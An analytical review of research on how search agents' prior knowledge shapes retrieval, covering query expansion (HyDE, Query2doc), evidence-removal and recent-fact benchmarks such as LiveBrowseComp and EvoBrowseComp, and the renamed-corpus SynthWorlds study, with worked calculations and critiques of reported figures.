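The keyword search uses a standard formula called BM25, which gives more weight to rare words. If a corpus has N documents and a word occurs in n of them, the word's weight is

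ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The full formula also adjusts for how often the word occurs in a document and for the document's length.

HyDE works with meaning instead of exact words, using a retriever that matches lists of numbers, as in Lewis and colleagues' pipeline. It searches with the average of g(q) and g(d), the lists for the question q and the imagined passage d:

v = (g(q) + g(d)) / 2

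Both methods keep the original question in the search, so the imagined passage shifts the results without completely determining them.

### An example with the wrong president

Suppose again that a model's training data end in 2017 and that it searches a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Someone asks "Who is the President of Peru?" and the model generates this hypothetical passage: "Pedro Pablo Kuczynski is the President of Peru. An economist, he took office in July 2016."

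In a hypothetical corpus of a million passages, "president" occurs in 50,000, "Peru" in 5,000 and "Kuczynski" in 100. The formula gives these words weights of about 3.0, 5.3 and 9.2. For simplicity, this example adds a matching word's weight once for each time the word occurs in the query and ignores all other words. One passage calls Martín Vizcarra the president of Peru, and an older one calls Kuczynski the president of Peru.

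| Query | Score of the Vizcarra passage | Score of the Kuczynski passage |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| One copy of the question and the imagined passage | 16.6 | 25.8 |
| Five copies of the question and the imagined passage | 49.8 | 59.0 |

The two passages score equally when the query is only the question. Adding the imagined passage ranks the outdated passage first, because those two share a rare name that the other passage lacks. Repeating the question five times in the query cuts the lead from 55% to about 18% but doesn't change the order. A search tool that returns only five passages could return only ones about Kuczynski.

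HyDE can fail in the same way. Suppose the retriever represented each text with two numbers, one for how much the text concerns Peru's presidency and one that is positive for Kuczynski and negative for Vizcarra. (Real retrievers use hundreds of numbers without such simple meanings.) Let the question be (1, 0), the imagined passage and the Kuczynski passage both be (0.6, 0.8), and the Vizcarra passage be (0.6, −0.8). To score a match, the retriever multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results. The question alone scores 0.6 with both the Kuczynski and Vizcarra passages. Averaging the question with the imagined passage gives (0.8, 0.4), which scores 0.80 with the Kuczynski passage and 0.16 with the Vizcarra passage.

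A search with the wrong name can still find the right answer. If the query names Kuczynski, a passage saying that Vizcarra replaced him also contains that rare name, so it would score as well as an outdated passage. Articles about office-holders often mention their predecessors, so this kind of mistake is relatively easy to recover from. But if the model guessed the wrong author for an obscure novel, the page with the right author would probably not mention the wrong one.

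Whether the search finds an updated article also depends on how someone edits the corpus. If they replace a name in an existing article, the rest of the article still resembles the passage the model generates for the search, so the search will probably find it. If they withdraw the article and write a new one in different words, the generated passage may match old material elsewhere in the corpus better than it matches the replacement.

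Search agents usually write short queries instead of whole passages, but a query that names Kuczynski has the same effect. Such names can come from the model itself, as in the model-originated queries that *LiveBrowseComp* counted, or from a guess in the user's question.

### Gains that depend on prior knowledge

Yoon and colleagues suspected that these methods work mainly when the model has already learned the facts it is supposed to find and includes them in the imagined document. They tested this on fact-checking, where a system receives a claim, retrieves evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it. They used seven models and three benchmarks: FEVER, which checks claims against Wikipedia; SciFact, which checks scientific claims against paper abstracts; and AVeriTeC, which checks claims against web pages. For each claim, people have identified or written the evidence that settles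 it, called gold evidence.

For every claim, Yoon and colleagues compared the model's imagined document with the gold evidence.

1. They split the document into sentences and removed any that merely repeated the claim.
2. They paired each remaining sentence with each piece of gold evidence. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the evidence implied the sentence, contradicted it or did neither.
3. They called the claim "matched" if the evidence implied at least one sentence, and "unmatched" otherwise.

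The share of matched claims ranged from 27.6% to 83.5%, depending on the model, method and benchmark. It was generally highest on FEVER, as one would expect if models have more knowledge of Wikipedia than of scientific papers. Two members of the team also read the documents generated for 500 AVeriTeC claims by one model for each method. They judged that 50.8% of the Query2doc documents and 59.6% of the HyDE documents contained gold evidence. The automatic figures for all AVeriTeC claims were close to these, at 48.1% and 62.3%.

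The next table gives the results when GPT-4o-mini writes the documents. Each figure is the share of the gold evidence that appeared in the top five results. Plain search uses the claim alone as the query.

| Benchmark and method | Plain search, all claims | With imagined document, all claims | Matched claims | Unmatched claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 23.8% |
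| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 23.4% |
| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 50.8% |

Imagined documents improved retrieval overall, but the results were much better for matched claims than for unmatched ones, where they were worse than the average for plain search. AVeriTeC showed the same pattern under a different measure, which it needs because people wrote its gold evidence in their own words.

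The results for plain search cover all the claims together, so they don't show whether imagined documents help when the model knows the facts and do harm when it doesn't. Unmatched claims may just be harder. On FEVER with Query2doc, 75.8% of claims were matched, and plain search found 31.0% of the evidence overall. That figure could combine 33.3% for matched claims with 23.8% for the rest, in which case the imagined documents made no difference to the unmatched claims. It could also be 31.0% in both groups, in which case the imagined documents lowered the result for unmatched claims by about 7 percentage points. Testing plain search on each group separately would settle this.

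Results from the other models slightly weaken the evidence for harm. With HyDE on FEVER, four of the seven did better on unmatched claims than plain search did on all claims. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, reached 30.4%, compared with 26.8% for plain search. None did better with Query2doc on the same benchmark.

The unmatched group also mixes documents that state something false with documents that are vague or discuss other true facts. The study therefore doesn't measure how often a wrong name misdirects a search, as in the example about Peru. A match doesn't prove that the model saw the evidence in training, and Yoon and colleagues don't claim that it does. A model could sometimes write a true sentence by making a sensible guess from the claim.

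The difference between the groups still matters for anyone who relies on search to correct a model. Retrieval worked best on claims where the model could already state some of the evidence. Those searches can usefully supply a source for the model's answer, but they are less likely to change it. Most of the searches that could correct a wrong answer are for claims where these methods did worst.

### Knowledge that improves a query

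A model should sometimes search with terms the user didn't use. People who know a field find things faster because they know what experts call them. Someone who asks why their fingers turn white in the cold will find more medical literature by searching for "Raynaud's phenomenon", and a model that knows the term can supply it. The overall gains from Query2doc and HyDE are evidence that such knowledge helps.

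Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, built a system around this idea. Before searching, a model predicts words that a relevant document would probably contain but that the question leaves out. The system then checks these words against the corpus and drops any that occur nowhere in it or in too many documents to be useful. Finally, it makes a single keyword search,

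score = BM25(original question) + w × BM25(added words)

where w sets how much the added words count. A model can also prepare the corpus in advance by adding search terms to each document, such as synonyms and abbreviations that the document doesn't use.

Yang and colleagues report that their system retrieved better on average across ten benchmarks than the other systems they compared. They also searched 25.6 million Wikipedia documents for the pages relevant to 232 difficult questions from BrowseComp. The system searched once per question and found 15.27% of those pages in its top ten results and 36.14% in its top hundred. It did better than agents built on Perplexity, a commercial search service, even though those agents could search repeatedly for up to 100 turns. No model added terms to the documents for this test, but the system did use Wikipedia's own categories.

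The instructions forbid the model from guessing the answer when it adds words to the query. Yang and colleagues explain that naming a particular person or date would pull the search towards that candidate. In the Peru example, the model could add "head of state" or "inauguration", which suit any president, but not "Kuczynski". The results above are for the whole system, so they don't show how much this rule contributes.

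The rule excludes terms that the check against the corpus would allow. "Kuczynski", for example, would easily pass the check because it occurs in the December 2018 Wikipedia and is fairly rare there. The rule doesn't protect completely, because a model that believes Kuczynski is president might still add "2016 election", which also favours pages about him.

Banning guesses can also add many searches for an agent that guesses well, because some questions describe their answer so indirectly that the quickest approach is to think of a candidate and look it up. When the agent does this, the words it adds to the candidate's name matter a good deal. For example, searching for "Kuczynski resignation" would lead almost directly to Vizcarra.

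## Removing the answer from the search index

When the *LiveBrowseComp* team deleted the documents supporting each answer from the search index, six models scored far lower with a search tool than without one. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents mostly use search to confirm what they already know. But the result could instead mean that an agent will drop something it knows when the documents don't support it.

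### Questions with labelled documents

The test needs questions whose supporting documents someone has already identified. It starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find and easy to check. The question writers chose each answer first, then described it with obscure clues. One question asks for the name of a school that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the writers confirmed that the models of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing, could not solve the questions.

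Questions like these reward guessing, so some guess-and-check behaviour may come from the benchmark and not from the agents.

BrowseComp has no documents of its own, since agents search the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) added a fixed corpus in three steps.

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer, and had it find web pages that supported each clue.
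2. Fourteen student annotators spent over 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue, and looked for more pages where they didn't.
3. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the researchers added the pages that Google returned for them.

This left 830 questions and 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, which support its clues, 2.9 gold documents, which contain the final answer, and about 76 hard negatives, which are the pages from step 3 that look relevant but don't carry a supporting label. The labelled documents are nearly always sufficient. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the labelled documents for each question at once.

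### Answers without any search

To find out what models already knew, *LiveBrowseComp* removed all tools and gave each model four attempts at every question, counting a question as answered if any attempt was right. On BrowseComp, six models scored between 20.4% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 44.5% (MiniMax M2.5). Kimi-K2.6 scored 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart. Search tools raised MiniMax's BrowseComp score by 28.5 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 49.4.

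These figures can overstate what a user would see, because a user normally gets one answer. MiniMax's accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 11%, if it got each of those questions right only once in four tries, to 44.5%, if it got them right every time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had its step-by-step reasoning switched off in the closed-book test, while the GLM and Kimi models reasoned first, so part of DeepSeek's large gain from search may come from reasoning.

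The models may also have seen the benchmark itself. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic, which makes Claude, that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. A model trained on such data could learn which answer goes with a question without knowing any of the facts that connect them. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that leakage can't be the whole explanation, because a model with broad knowledge could solve questions it had never seen. This is plausible, but none of the paper's tests separates the effect of leaked answers from that of broad knowledge.

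MiniMax M2.5's score is somewhat suspicious. It scored almost twice as high as any other model in the removal test, yet at 230 billion parameters it is the smallest of the models whose size is public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about seven times larger. Bigger models usually remember more facts, so MiniMax's score seems more likely to come from something specific to its training, perhaps leaked answers or practice on similar questions, than from broad knowledge. New questions about the same facts would help to settle this, because a model that had only memorised the original question-answer pairs would not do well on them.

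Leakage matters less for the removal test than for the benchmark's reputation, because the model had its answer before it searched, wherever that answer came from. A failed search might more easily lead the model to drop a leaked answer, though, because the model would have no supporting facts.

### Search with the supporting documents removed

For the removal test, the researchers built a search index from the BrowseComp-Plus corpus without any of the evidence or gold documents. The agents could search as usual but found only irrelevant pages and hard negatives. In the scores below, a question again counts as answered if any of four attempts was right.

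| Model | No search tool | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with none. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the two conditions also had different instructions. The closed-book prompt told the model to commit to an answer and, when uncertain, to "make your best educated guess". The standard search prompt asked for cross-checked sources and told the model to "avoid unsupported speculation". (The Kimi models had their own search prompt.) When an agent ran out of steps, it was asked for a final answer based on the information it had gathered, which did not encourage it to answer from memory.

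The scoring adds to the problem because the language model that judged the answers marked missing answers as incorrect, and the study does not report wrong and missing answers separately. If we ignore the complication of four attempts, MiniMax's fall from 44.5% to 8.0% could mean that the agent never switched to a false answer but declined to answer 82% of the questions it could answer correctly. It could equally mean that the agent always answered but usually switched to a false answer.

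### Wrong answers or no answers

Other experiments suggest that declining to answer could account for much of the fall. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) built a research assistant that searches a laboratory's own collection of papers, and tested it on 199 questions about scientific literature. As a comparison, they gave the models the top five search results without letting them search further. The models did worse with these results than with no documents at all.

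| Model | Condition | Correct | Declined to answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | No documents | 38.7% | 4.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Five documents | 21.1% | 49.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | No documents | 33.7% | 22.6% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Five documents | 12.6% | 74.9% | 50.0% |

When the models answered, they were about as accurate as before, so nearly all of the loss came from questions they declined to answer. Fischer and colleagues explain that when the right paper wasn't among the five, the models concluded from its absence that they couldn't answer.

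They also asked the assistant 50 questions using the full collection, and again after deleting the 49 papers the questions came from, with web access switched off. Of the questions it had answered correctly with the papers in place, it now declined to answer about 90% when running on the Qwen models and about 80% when running on a smaller OpenAI model. Its designers built it to decline in such cases, with a component that must quote a supporting sentence or give no answer, so these rates are weak evidence about agents in general.

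Models differ a great deal in how readily they decline. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, and supplied passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. Google's Gemma declined to answer in 57.8% of cases, Qwen3.5 in 41.8%, OpenAI's gpt-oss in 31.9% and Nvidia's Nemotron in 0.6%. Without any passages, the rates for Gemma and Qwen3.5 were only 8.5% and 2.0%. (The figures combine several prompts, most of which reminded the model of its earlier answer.)

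Agents that search for themselves can also fail to finish. In another of Pagadala and colleagues' experiments, Nemotron ended 118 of 203 search runs without an answer that the scoring program could read, and Qwen3.5 ended 50 of 199 that way. In 106 of its 118 unfinished runs, Nemotron had used all 20 allowed rounds. The *LiveBrowseComp* agents had up to 250 steps, but an agent whose evidence has been deleted has more reason than most to keep searching until it reaches the limit.

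None of these studies tested the models in the removal experiment under the same conditions, so we don't know how many answers there were wrong and how many were missing. Counting the two separately, and giving the same instruction to guess in both conditions, would show this with little extra work.

### Misleading documents in the index

Some of the agents probably did switch to a false answer. The hard negatives came from searches on parts of each question, so they tend to match one or two clues but not the rest. For example, a page about a different school with a three-day event in 2002 gives the agent another possible answer. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the collapse partly to such pages.

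Pagadala and colleagues' data offer some support. When they reminded models of their earlier answer, described it as an uncertain guess, and supplied no passages, 84.2% of the answers given repeated it. When they added on-topic passages that contained neither the right answer nor the earlier one, the share fell to 58.6%. Both figures exclude cases where the model declined to answer, so part of the fall could reflect a difference in which questions the models answered. Still, passages that didn't mention the earlier answer seem to have led models to change it.

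The removal experiment did not test an index with the hard negatives deleted too, leaving only irrelevant pages. If scores in that index stayed near 6%, the missing support would be the cause of the low scores, whereas a recovery to 20% would mean the hard negatives were the cause.

The hard negatives may also contain some real support. The annotators checked the documents found in steps 1 and 2, but Chen, Ma and colleagues do not describe a similar check of the pages from Google. Any supporting page left among the hard negatives would have raised the scores in the removal test, so some of the remaining 6.2% may not come from memory.

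### Confirming a belief or giving it up

The researchers call the pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence". They say that agents form a hypothesis from memory and search for support, and that this process breaks down when they find none. They argue that a robust agent would discount uninformative results and keep its plausible answer.

On average, the agents could answer a quarter of the questions correctly from their own knowledge, but they mostly failed to give those answers when they found no supporting documents. An agent with confirmation bias, in the usual sense, would have kept its answers, as GPT-4 did in Xie and colleagues' tests with mixed passages. Deletions from the corpus alone therefore had a large effect on the agents' conclusions.

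The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. An agent may draw a candidate answer from memory, then keep or reject it based on what it finds in the corpus. Someone who controls the corpus would then have a kind of veto over the agent's conclusions, but much less influence over which candidates it considers.

Giving up a correct answer can also be reasonable. Let p be the agent's confidence in its answer before it searches, s the chance of finding support if the answer is right, and f the chance of finding apparent support if it is wrong. After a search that finds nothing, the confidence should be

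p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose, as an invented example, that p = 0.6 and f = 0.1. If the agent expects a good search tool to find support for a right answer 90% of the time, finding none should lower its confidence from 60% to about 14%. If it expects support only 30% of the time, its confidence should fall only to about 54%. Nobody told the agents that the supporting documents were missing, so an agent that trusted its search tool had good reason to abandon its answer.

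Fischer and colleagues count declining to answer as correct when the source paper is missing, while *LiveBrowseComp* counts it as a failure. Declining would suit a hospital that has withdrawn a treatment guideline, but a person asking a factual question would rather have the remembered answer, ideally with a warning that the search didn't support it.

The removal test measures only part of what the hospital would need to know. It counts correct answers, so it can't show whether agents drop false answers as readily as true ones. It also doesn't supply a new answer to replace the old one, and an agent that drops an unsupported answer may still fail to find a new document that contradicts that answer.

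### Where queries come from

To explain the collapse, the researchers traced the agents' searches on BrowseComp-Plus and labelled each query model-originated or retrieval-originated, depending on where its key information first appeared. Overall, more than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* puts it at 70% to 80% towards the end, based on the study's chart.

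The rise is a little surprising, because an agent has more documents to draw on as it searches. It suggests that agents whose early searches fail go back to their own ideas instead of following leads in the results. The researchers also report, without giving a figure, that agents often just reword the query after a failed search.

But a model-originated query isn't necessarily a guess at the answer. One of the researchers' example questions describes a film company named after a budgeting method from the 1970s in which each cycle starts from zero. An agent that searches for "zero-based budgeting" has taken the term from memory, and it could hardly make progress otherwise. Yang and colleagues' retrieval system deliberately adds this kind of knowledge to a query. The measure groups such a search with a search for a film that the agent already suspects is the answer, although only the second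 search checks a belief.

The labels are also unclear for other queries. A query may repeat the user's own words, which come from neither the model's reasoning nor a document, or it may contain a conclusion the model drew by combining two retrieved pages. The study gives no rule for such cases and reports no check of how consistently the labels were applied. Models probably do lead much of their own searching, but we can't read "more than half" as the share of searches that verify a remembered answer.

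### Supporting evidence that agents don't use

When a search did return a document that supported the answer, the researchers counted it as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. DeepSeek v3.2 used 32.2% of supporting retrievals, Kimi-K2.5 31.5%, MiniMax M2.5 30.8% and GLM 5.1 24.7%.

These rates are less alarming than they look because they apply to each retrieval, not each question. If an agent retrieves four supporting documents and has an independent 30% chance of using each, it will use at least one 76% of the time. An agent may also not need a document that repeats what it learned from an earlier one.

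An agent does not always read the documents that its search returns, either. In Chen, Ma and colleagues' tests, the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, or a few hundred words. For 13.5% of questions, no gold document contained the answer in that part. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) examined a different system, which selects passages from the pages it finds. It left out 42.7% of the verified supporting passages available to it. Agents may also fail to open a useful page. When Pagadala and colleagues placed the page with the answer at the top of the first search results, their two agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs.

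Low use therefore combines failures to open a source with failures to accept what it says. These need different fixes: longer extracts could help an agent that never saw the passage but would do little for one that read it and ignored it.

### What a better search tool adds

Chen, Ma and colleagues tested the same models with the same documents and changed only the retriever. They compared BM25, which matches keywords, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches texts by meaning. If search mainly confirmed what a model already remembered, the retriever's quality might matter little for questions the model couldn't answer beforehand.

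| Model and retriever | Accuracy | Labelled evidence found | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keywords | 55.9% | 61.7% | 23.2 |
| GPT-5, meaning | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1, keywords | 14.6% | 16.4% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1, meaning | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |

GPT-5 had the same memory in both conditions, so its 14-point gain must come from what the search returned. Some of the gain could still be confirmation, since a better retriever also makes it easier to find support for a correct guess. GPT-4.1's improvement is harder to explain that way, because its score rose from 14.6% with keyword search to 93.5% when it received every supporting document. For most questions, it evidently could use the documents but hadn't found them.

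### Questions about the past 90 days

The *LiveBrowseComp* team then built a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, whose answers models are unlikely to remember. It has 335 questions, and each depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the team built it. (Renaming the people and places in old documents is another way to take memory out of play.)

Annotators built questions from new entries in six regularly updated sources, covering world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. The team filtered out famous events and answers that might soon change. Reviewers then checked that each answer was correct and looked for older pages that would make the recent ones unnecessary. They dropped any question that any of three other people could solve within 30 minutes. One question started from an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026, which is unlikely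 to be in a model's training data.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. In the study's results, the drop ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 and averaged 28.6, although the study describes it as 25 to 40 points.

People found the two sets about equally hard. A separate group of annotators, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This supports the view that agents lost an advantage from memory rather than simply facing harder questions. The agents also took longer on the new benchmark. They solved many BrowseComp questions in only a few steps, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer, but rarely solved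 the new ones that quickly.

But the drop doesn't measure how much each model relies on memory. The table shows the six models from the removal test. The closed-book column counts a question as correct if the model succeeds in any of four attempts, while the search scores are averages over four attempts.

| Model | Closed-book | BrowseComp with search | LiveBrowseComp with search | Drop in points |
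|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

MiniMax could answer more than twice as many questions from memory as Kimi-K2.5, yet its score dropped by only about two points more than Kimi-K2.5's. One possible reason is that the other models could look up much of what MiniMax remembered. Another is that older facts help in ways a closed-book test doesn't measure, such as by giving an agent better search terms or helping it recognise a promising clue.

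The claim that rankings changed also needs qualifying, because most of the disagreement between the two benchmarks comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2. It rose from last to second among the seven open-weight models, while GLM 5.1 fell from first to third. The study reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. A calculation from the published scores gives 0.77 for all eleven models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2. The four commercial models take the top four places on the new benchmark and four of the top five on the old one.

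### A second benchmark of recent facts

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, EvoBrowseComp, differently, which makes it a useful comparison. Agents based on DeepSeek-V3.2 searched the web and wrote 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Each answer had to rest on a fact from 2026, though the clues could include older facts. Human reviewers checked half of the questions and found that 87.8% passed every quality test.

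Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 46.2% on the English questions with search and 9.0% without it. People solved 24% of the English questions within two hours. Without tools, most models scored below 5%, but scores were not as consistently low as on LiveBrowseComp, and Opus 4.8 reached 14.0% on the Chinese questions. It may have seen some of the facts in training or guessed from the older clues.

Both benchmarks show scores falling sharply when answers are recent. Wang and colleagues compared three models' scores with the same models' published BrowseComp results and found drops of 23 to 28 points in English. Part of the drop comes from how they selected questions, since they discarded any that all six of their test models could answer.

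DeepSeek v3.2 beat GLM 5.0 by 9 points on LiveBrowseComp, but on EvoBrowseComp's English questions it scored 23.0% to GLM-5's 39.2%. Wang and colleagues' limit of 40 tool calls may explain some of the difference. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, exceeded this limit on 75.5% of English questions at its highest reasoning setting and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. An agent's score on unfamiliar facts can therefore depend heavily on when it stops searching, even if its knowledge and the available documents stay the same.

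## Renaming everything in the corpus

An agent can't answer questions about recent facts from memory, but these are also different questions from the ones it can, so a lower score could partly reflect harder searches. It would be a closer comparison to ask the same question twice, once where the model's memory is useful and once where it isn't. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible with two corpora that match almost word for word except for names and dates. One describes real people, places and organisations, and the other replaces all their names with invented ones.

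### From a database entry to a question

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that links its entries through statements such as "Ryan Reynolds → place of birth → Vancouver". A network of such statements is called a knowledge graph. Gu and colleagues illustrate their method with Reynolds, a Canadian actor.

1. A program selects a well-connected part of the graph. Here it includes Reynolds's birthplace and the fact that Vancouver takes its name from George Vancouver.
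2. A language model invents a suitable name for each entry. Reynolds becomes Derek Veylan, Vancouver becomes Metronis and George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis, so the city still shares a name with the man. The program also adds 39 years to every date.
3. A language model writes an encyclopaedia-style article about Veylan from the renamed facts, including his birth in Metronis.
4. The model tags each name with its Wikidata entry, then puts the original names and dates back. This produces a matching article about Reynolds.
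5. A language model combines facts from different articles into a question, "Who is the namesake of the city where Derek Veylan was born?" The answer is Altheon Metronis. Swapping the names gives the same question about Reynolds, with the answer George Vancouver.

If the model wrote about Reynolds first, it might add details about him from its training. It has no such details about Derek Veylan, so it has to rely on the facts it was given.

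Robert Silverberg was born in Brooklyn in 1935 and won the Hugo Award for Best Novella in 1969. In the renamed corpus, he becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, who was born in Myrthwood in 1974 and won The Storyteller's Legacy in 2008. He is still a science fiction writer, because the method keeps general knowledge and removes only facts about particular names. To catch articles that were still recognisable, Gu and colleagues told a model that the names were fake, asked it to identify the original, and removed every article it got right.

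Each corpus has 6,290 articles (the paper's introduction says 6,920), with 1,200 questions that each need two to four articles to answer. Two researchers checked 798 facts against the articles and found no contradictions, and another researcher approved 30 pairs of questions.

The real-name corpus still has some faults. Of the six sample questions the paper prints from it, one is about when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the conversion missed. In another, Princess Margaret of Connaught is the godparent of the German emperor William I, who was born 85 years before her. Memory helps little with such questions, so if they are common, the comparison understates how much memory usually helps.

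### The knowledge advantage gap

Let P_R be a model's score with real names and P_S its score with invented (synthetic) ones. The knowledge advantage gap is

KA = P_R − P_S

The question-answering scores are F1 scores, which give 100 for an answer that matches the correct one and partial credit for shared words. Without any documents, GPT-5-mini scored 21.6 with real names and 0.2 with invented ones, a gap of 21.4 points.

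| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Search alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| All needed articles supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

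A single search raised GPT-5-mini's score by 28.2 points with real names and 24.2 with invented ones, widening the gap between them by 4.0 points. Gemini's gap widened by 1.3 points, which is well within the uncertainty, since each of its scores with search could be off by two points or more. Gu and colleagues say that this kind of search reinforces the models' reliance on memory, which seems too strong given how much it helped GPT-5-mini with both kinds of name.

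In the alternating method, the model writes one step of reasoning, searches again and repeats this up to ten times. The gap was smaller than in the closed-book results, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini. Two open-weight OpenAI models also had smaller gaps with this method than with a single search, but mainly because their real-name scores were lower. Gu and colleagues report that these two models struggled with the format the method requires.

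### Finding the documents

The gap disappeared when each model received ten articles, including all the ones it needed and some irrelevant ones. In this test, all four models did better with invented names, by 2.0 to 10.3 points. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory can distract a model from what it is reading. In any case, the models could clearly read and combine facts about unfamiliar names, so their difficulty must arise earlier, when the system looks for the articles.

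In GPT-5-mini's tests, the top five results of a single search contained 56.1% of the needed articles when the corpus used real names and 45.0% when it used invented ones. Alternating search with reasoning raised these figures to 58.9% and 52.2%.

But an 11-point difference in the articles found seems too small to explain a 25-point difference in the answers. A rough calculation suggests where the rest comes from. Suppose every question needs two articles and the search finds each one independently. Suppose also that the model does as well as in the last row of the table when it has both articles, and as well as in the first row otherwise.

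| | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding both articles | 31.5% | 20.3% |
| Points from questions with both articles | 27.7 | 18.2 |
| Points from memory on the other questions | 14.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | 42.5 | 18.4 |

The gap in this calculation is 24.1 points, close to the measured 25.4. The match is partly luck, because some questions need three or four articles and both calculated totals are lower than the measured scores. Still, memory accounts for about 15 of the 24 points and better search for only about 9. In both corpora, searches often miss an article, but with real names the model can sometimes fill in the missing information from memory.

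This could mislead someone who checks an agent's sources. The agent may find an article saying that Reynolds was born in Vancouver, then remember who the city is named after. Changing the article about Vancouver would not change its answer, because it never found that article.

### The index also depends on a language model

The drop from 56.1% to 45.0% must come from the search tool rather than from badly worded queries, because a single search uses the question itself as the query, and only the names in it differ between the two corpora. The tool, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to extract names and facts from every article when it builds its index, and it uses the model again when it searches. Gu and colleagues conclude that tools like this may work less well in unfamiliar corpora.

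The paper's main text says GPT-5-mini built the index, but the appendix says Gemini built the index for its own tests. The results of a single search were almost the same for all four models, which fits a shared index better than separate ones.

Someone who replaces a corpus may therefore have to deal with prior knowledge in both the agent and the search tool. If a company's documents are full of internal project names, the search tool could miss some of those documents even if the agent had no beliefs about the projects. Running the same questions through BM25, a keyword search, would show how much of the problem comes from the search tool, because BM25 gives an invented name the same weight as an equally rare real one.

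### Finding a page by its links

In Gu and colleagues' second task, the agent starts on one page and has to reach another by clicking links, without a search tool. For example, it might have to get from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. It can go back to earlier pages and has 30 steps. In one version it sees only the links on each page, and in the other it also sees the text. The table gives the share of 1,000 tasks in which the agent reached the target.

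| Model and version | Real names | Invented names | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, links only | 50.8% | 19.8% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, links and text | 52.3% | 30.6% | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, links only | 36.1% | 15.6% | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, links and text | 41.5% | 28.0% | 13.5 |

The other four models had gaps of 15.4 to 27.9 points with links only and 9.1 to 17.8 with text. Since the two corpora have the same links and no index is involved, these gaps must come from what the models know about the names. An agent that knows Hinton worked in Toronto and that Reynolds is Canadian has a good idea of where to click, while one looking for Derek Veylan has to learn such things from the pages.

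Page text helped mostly when names were invented. In that version the agent also saw the target page's text from the start, so before choosing a link it could find out, for example, which country an unfamiliar town was in.

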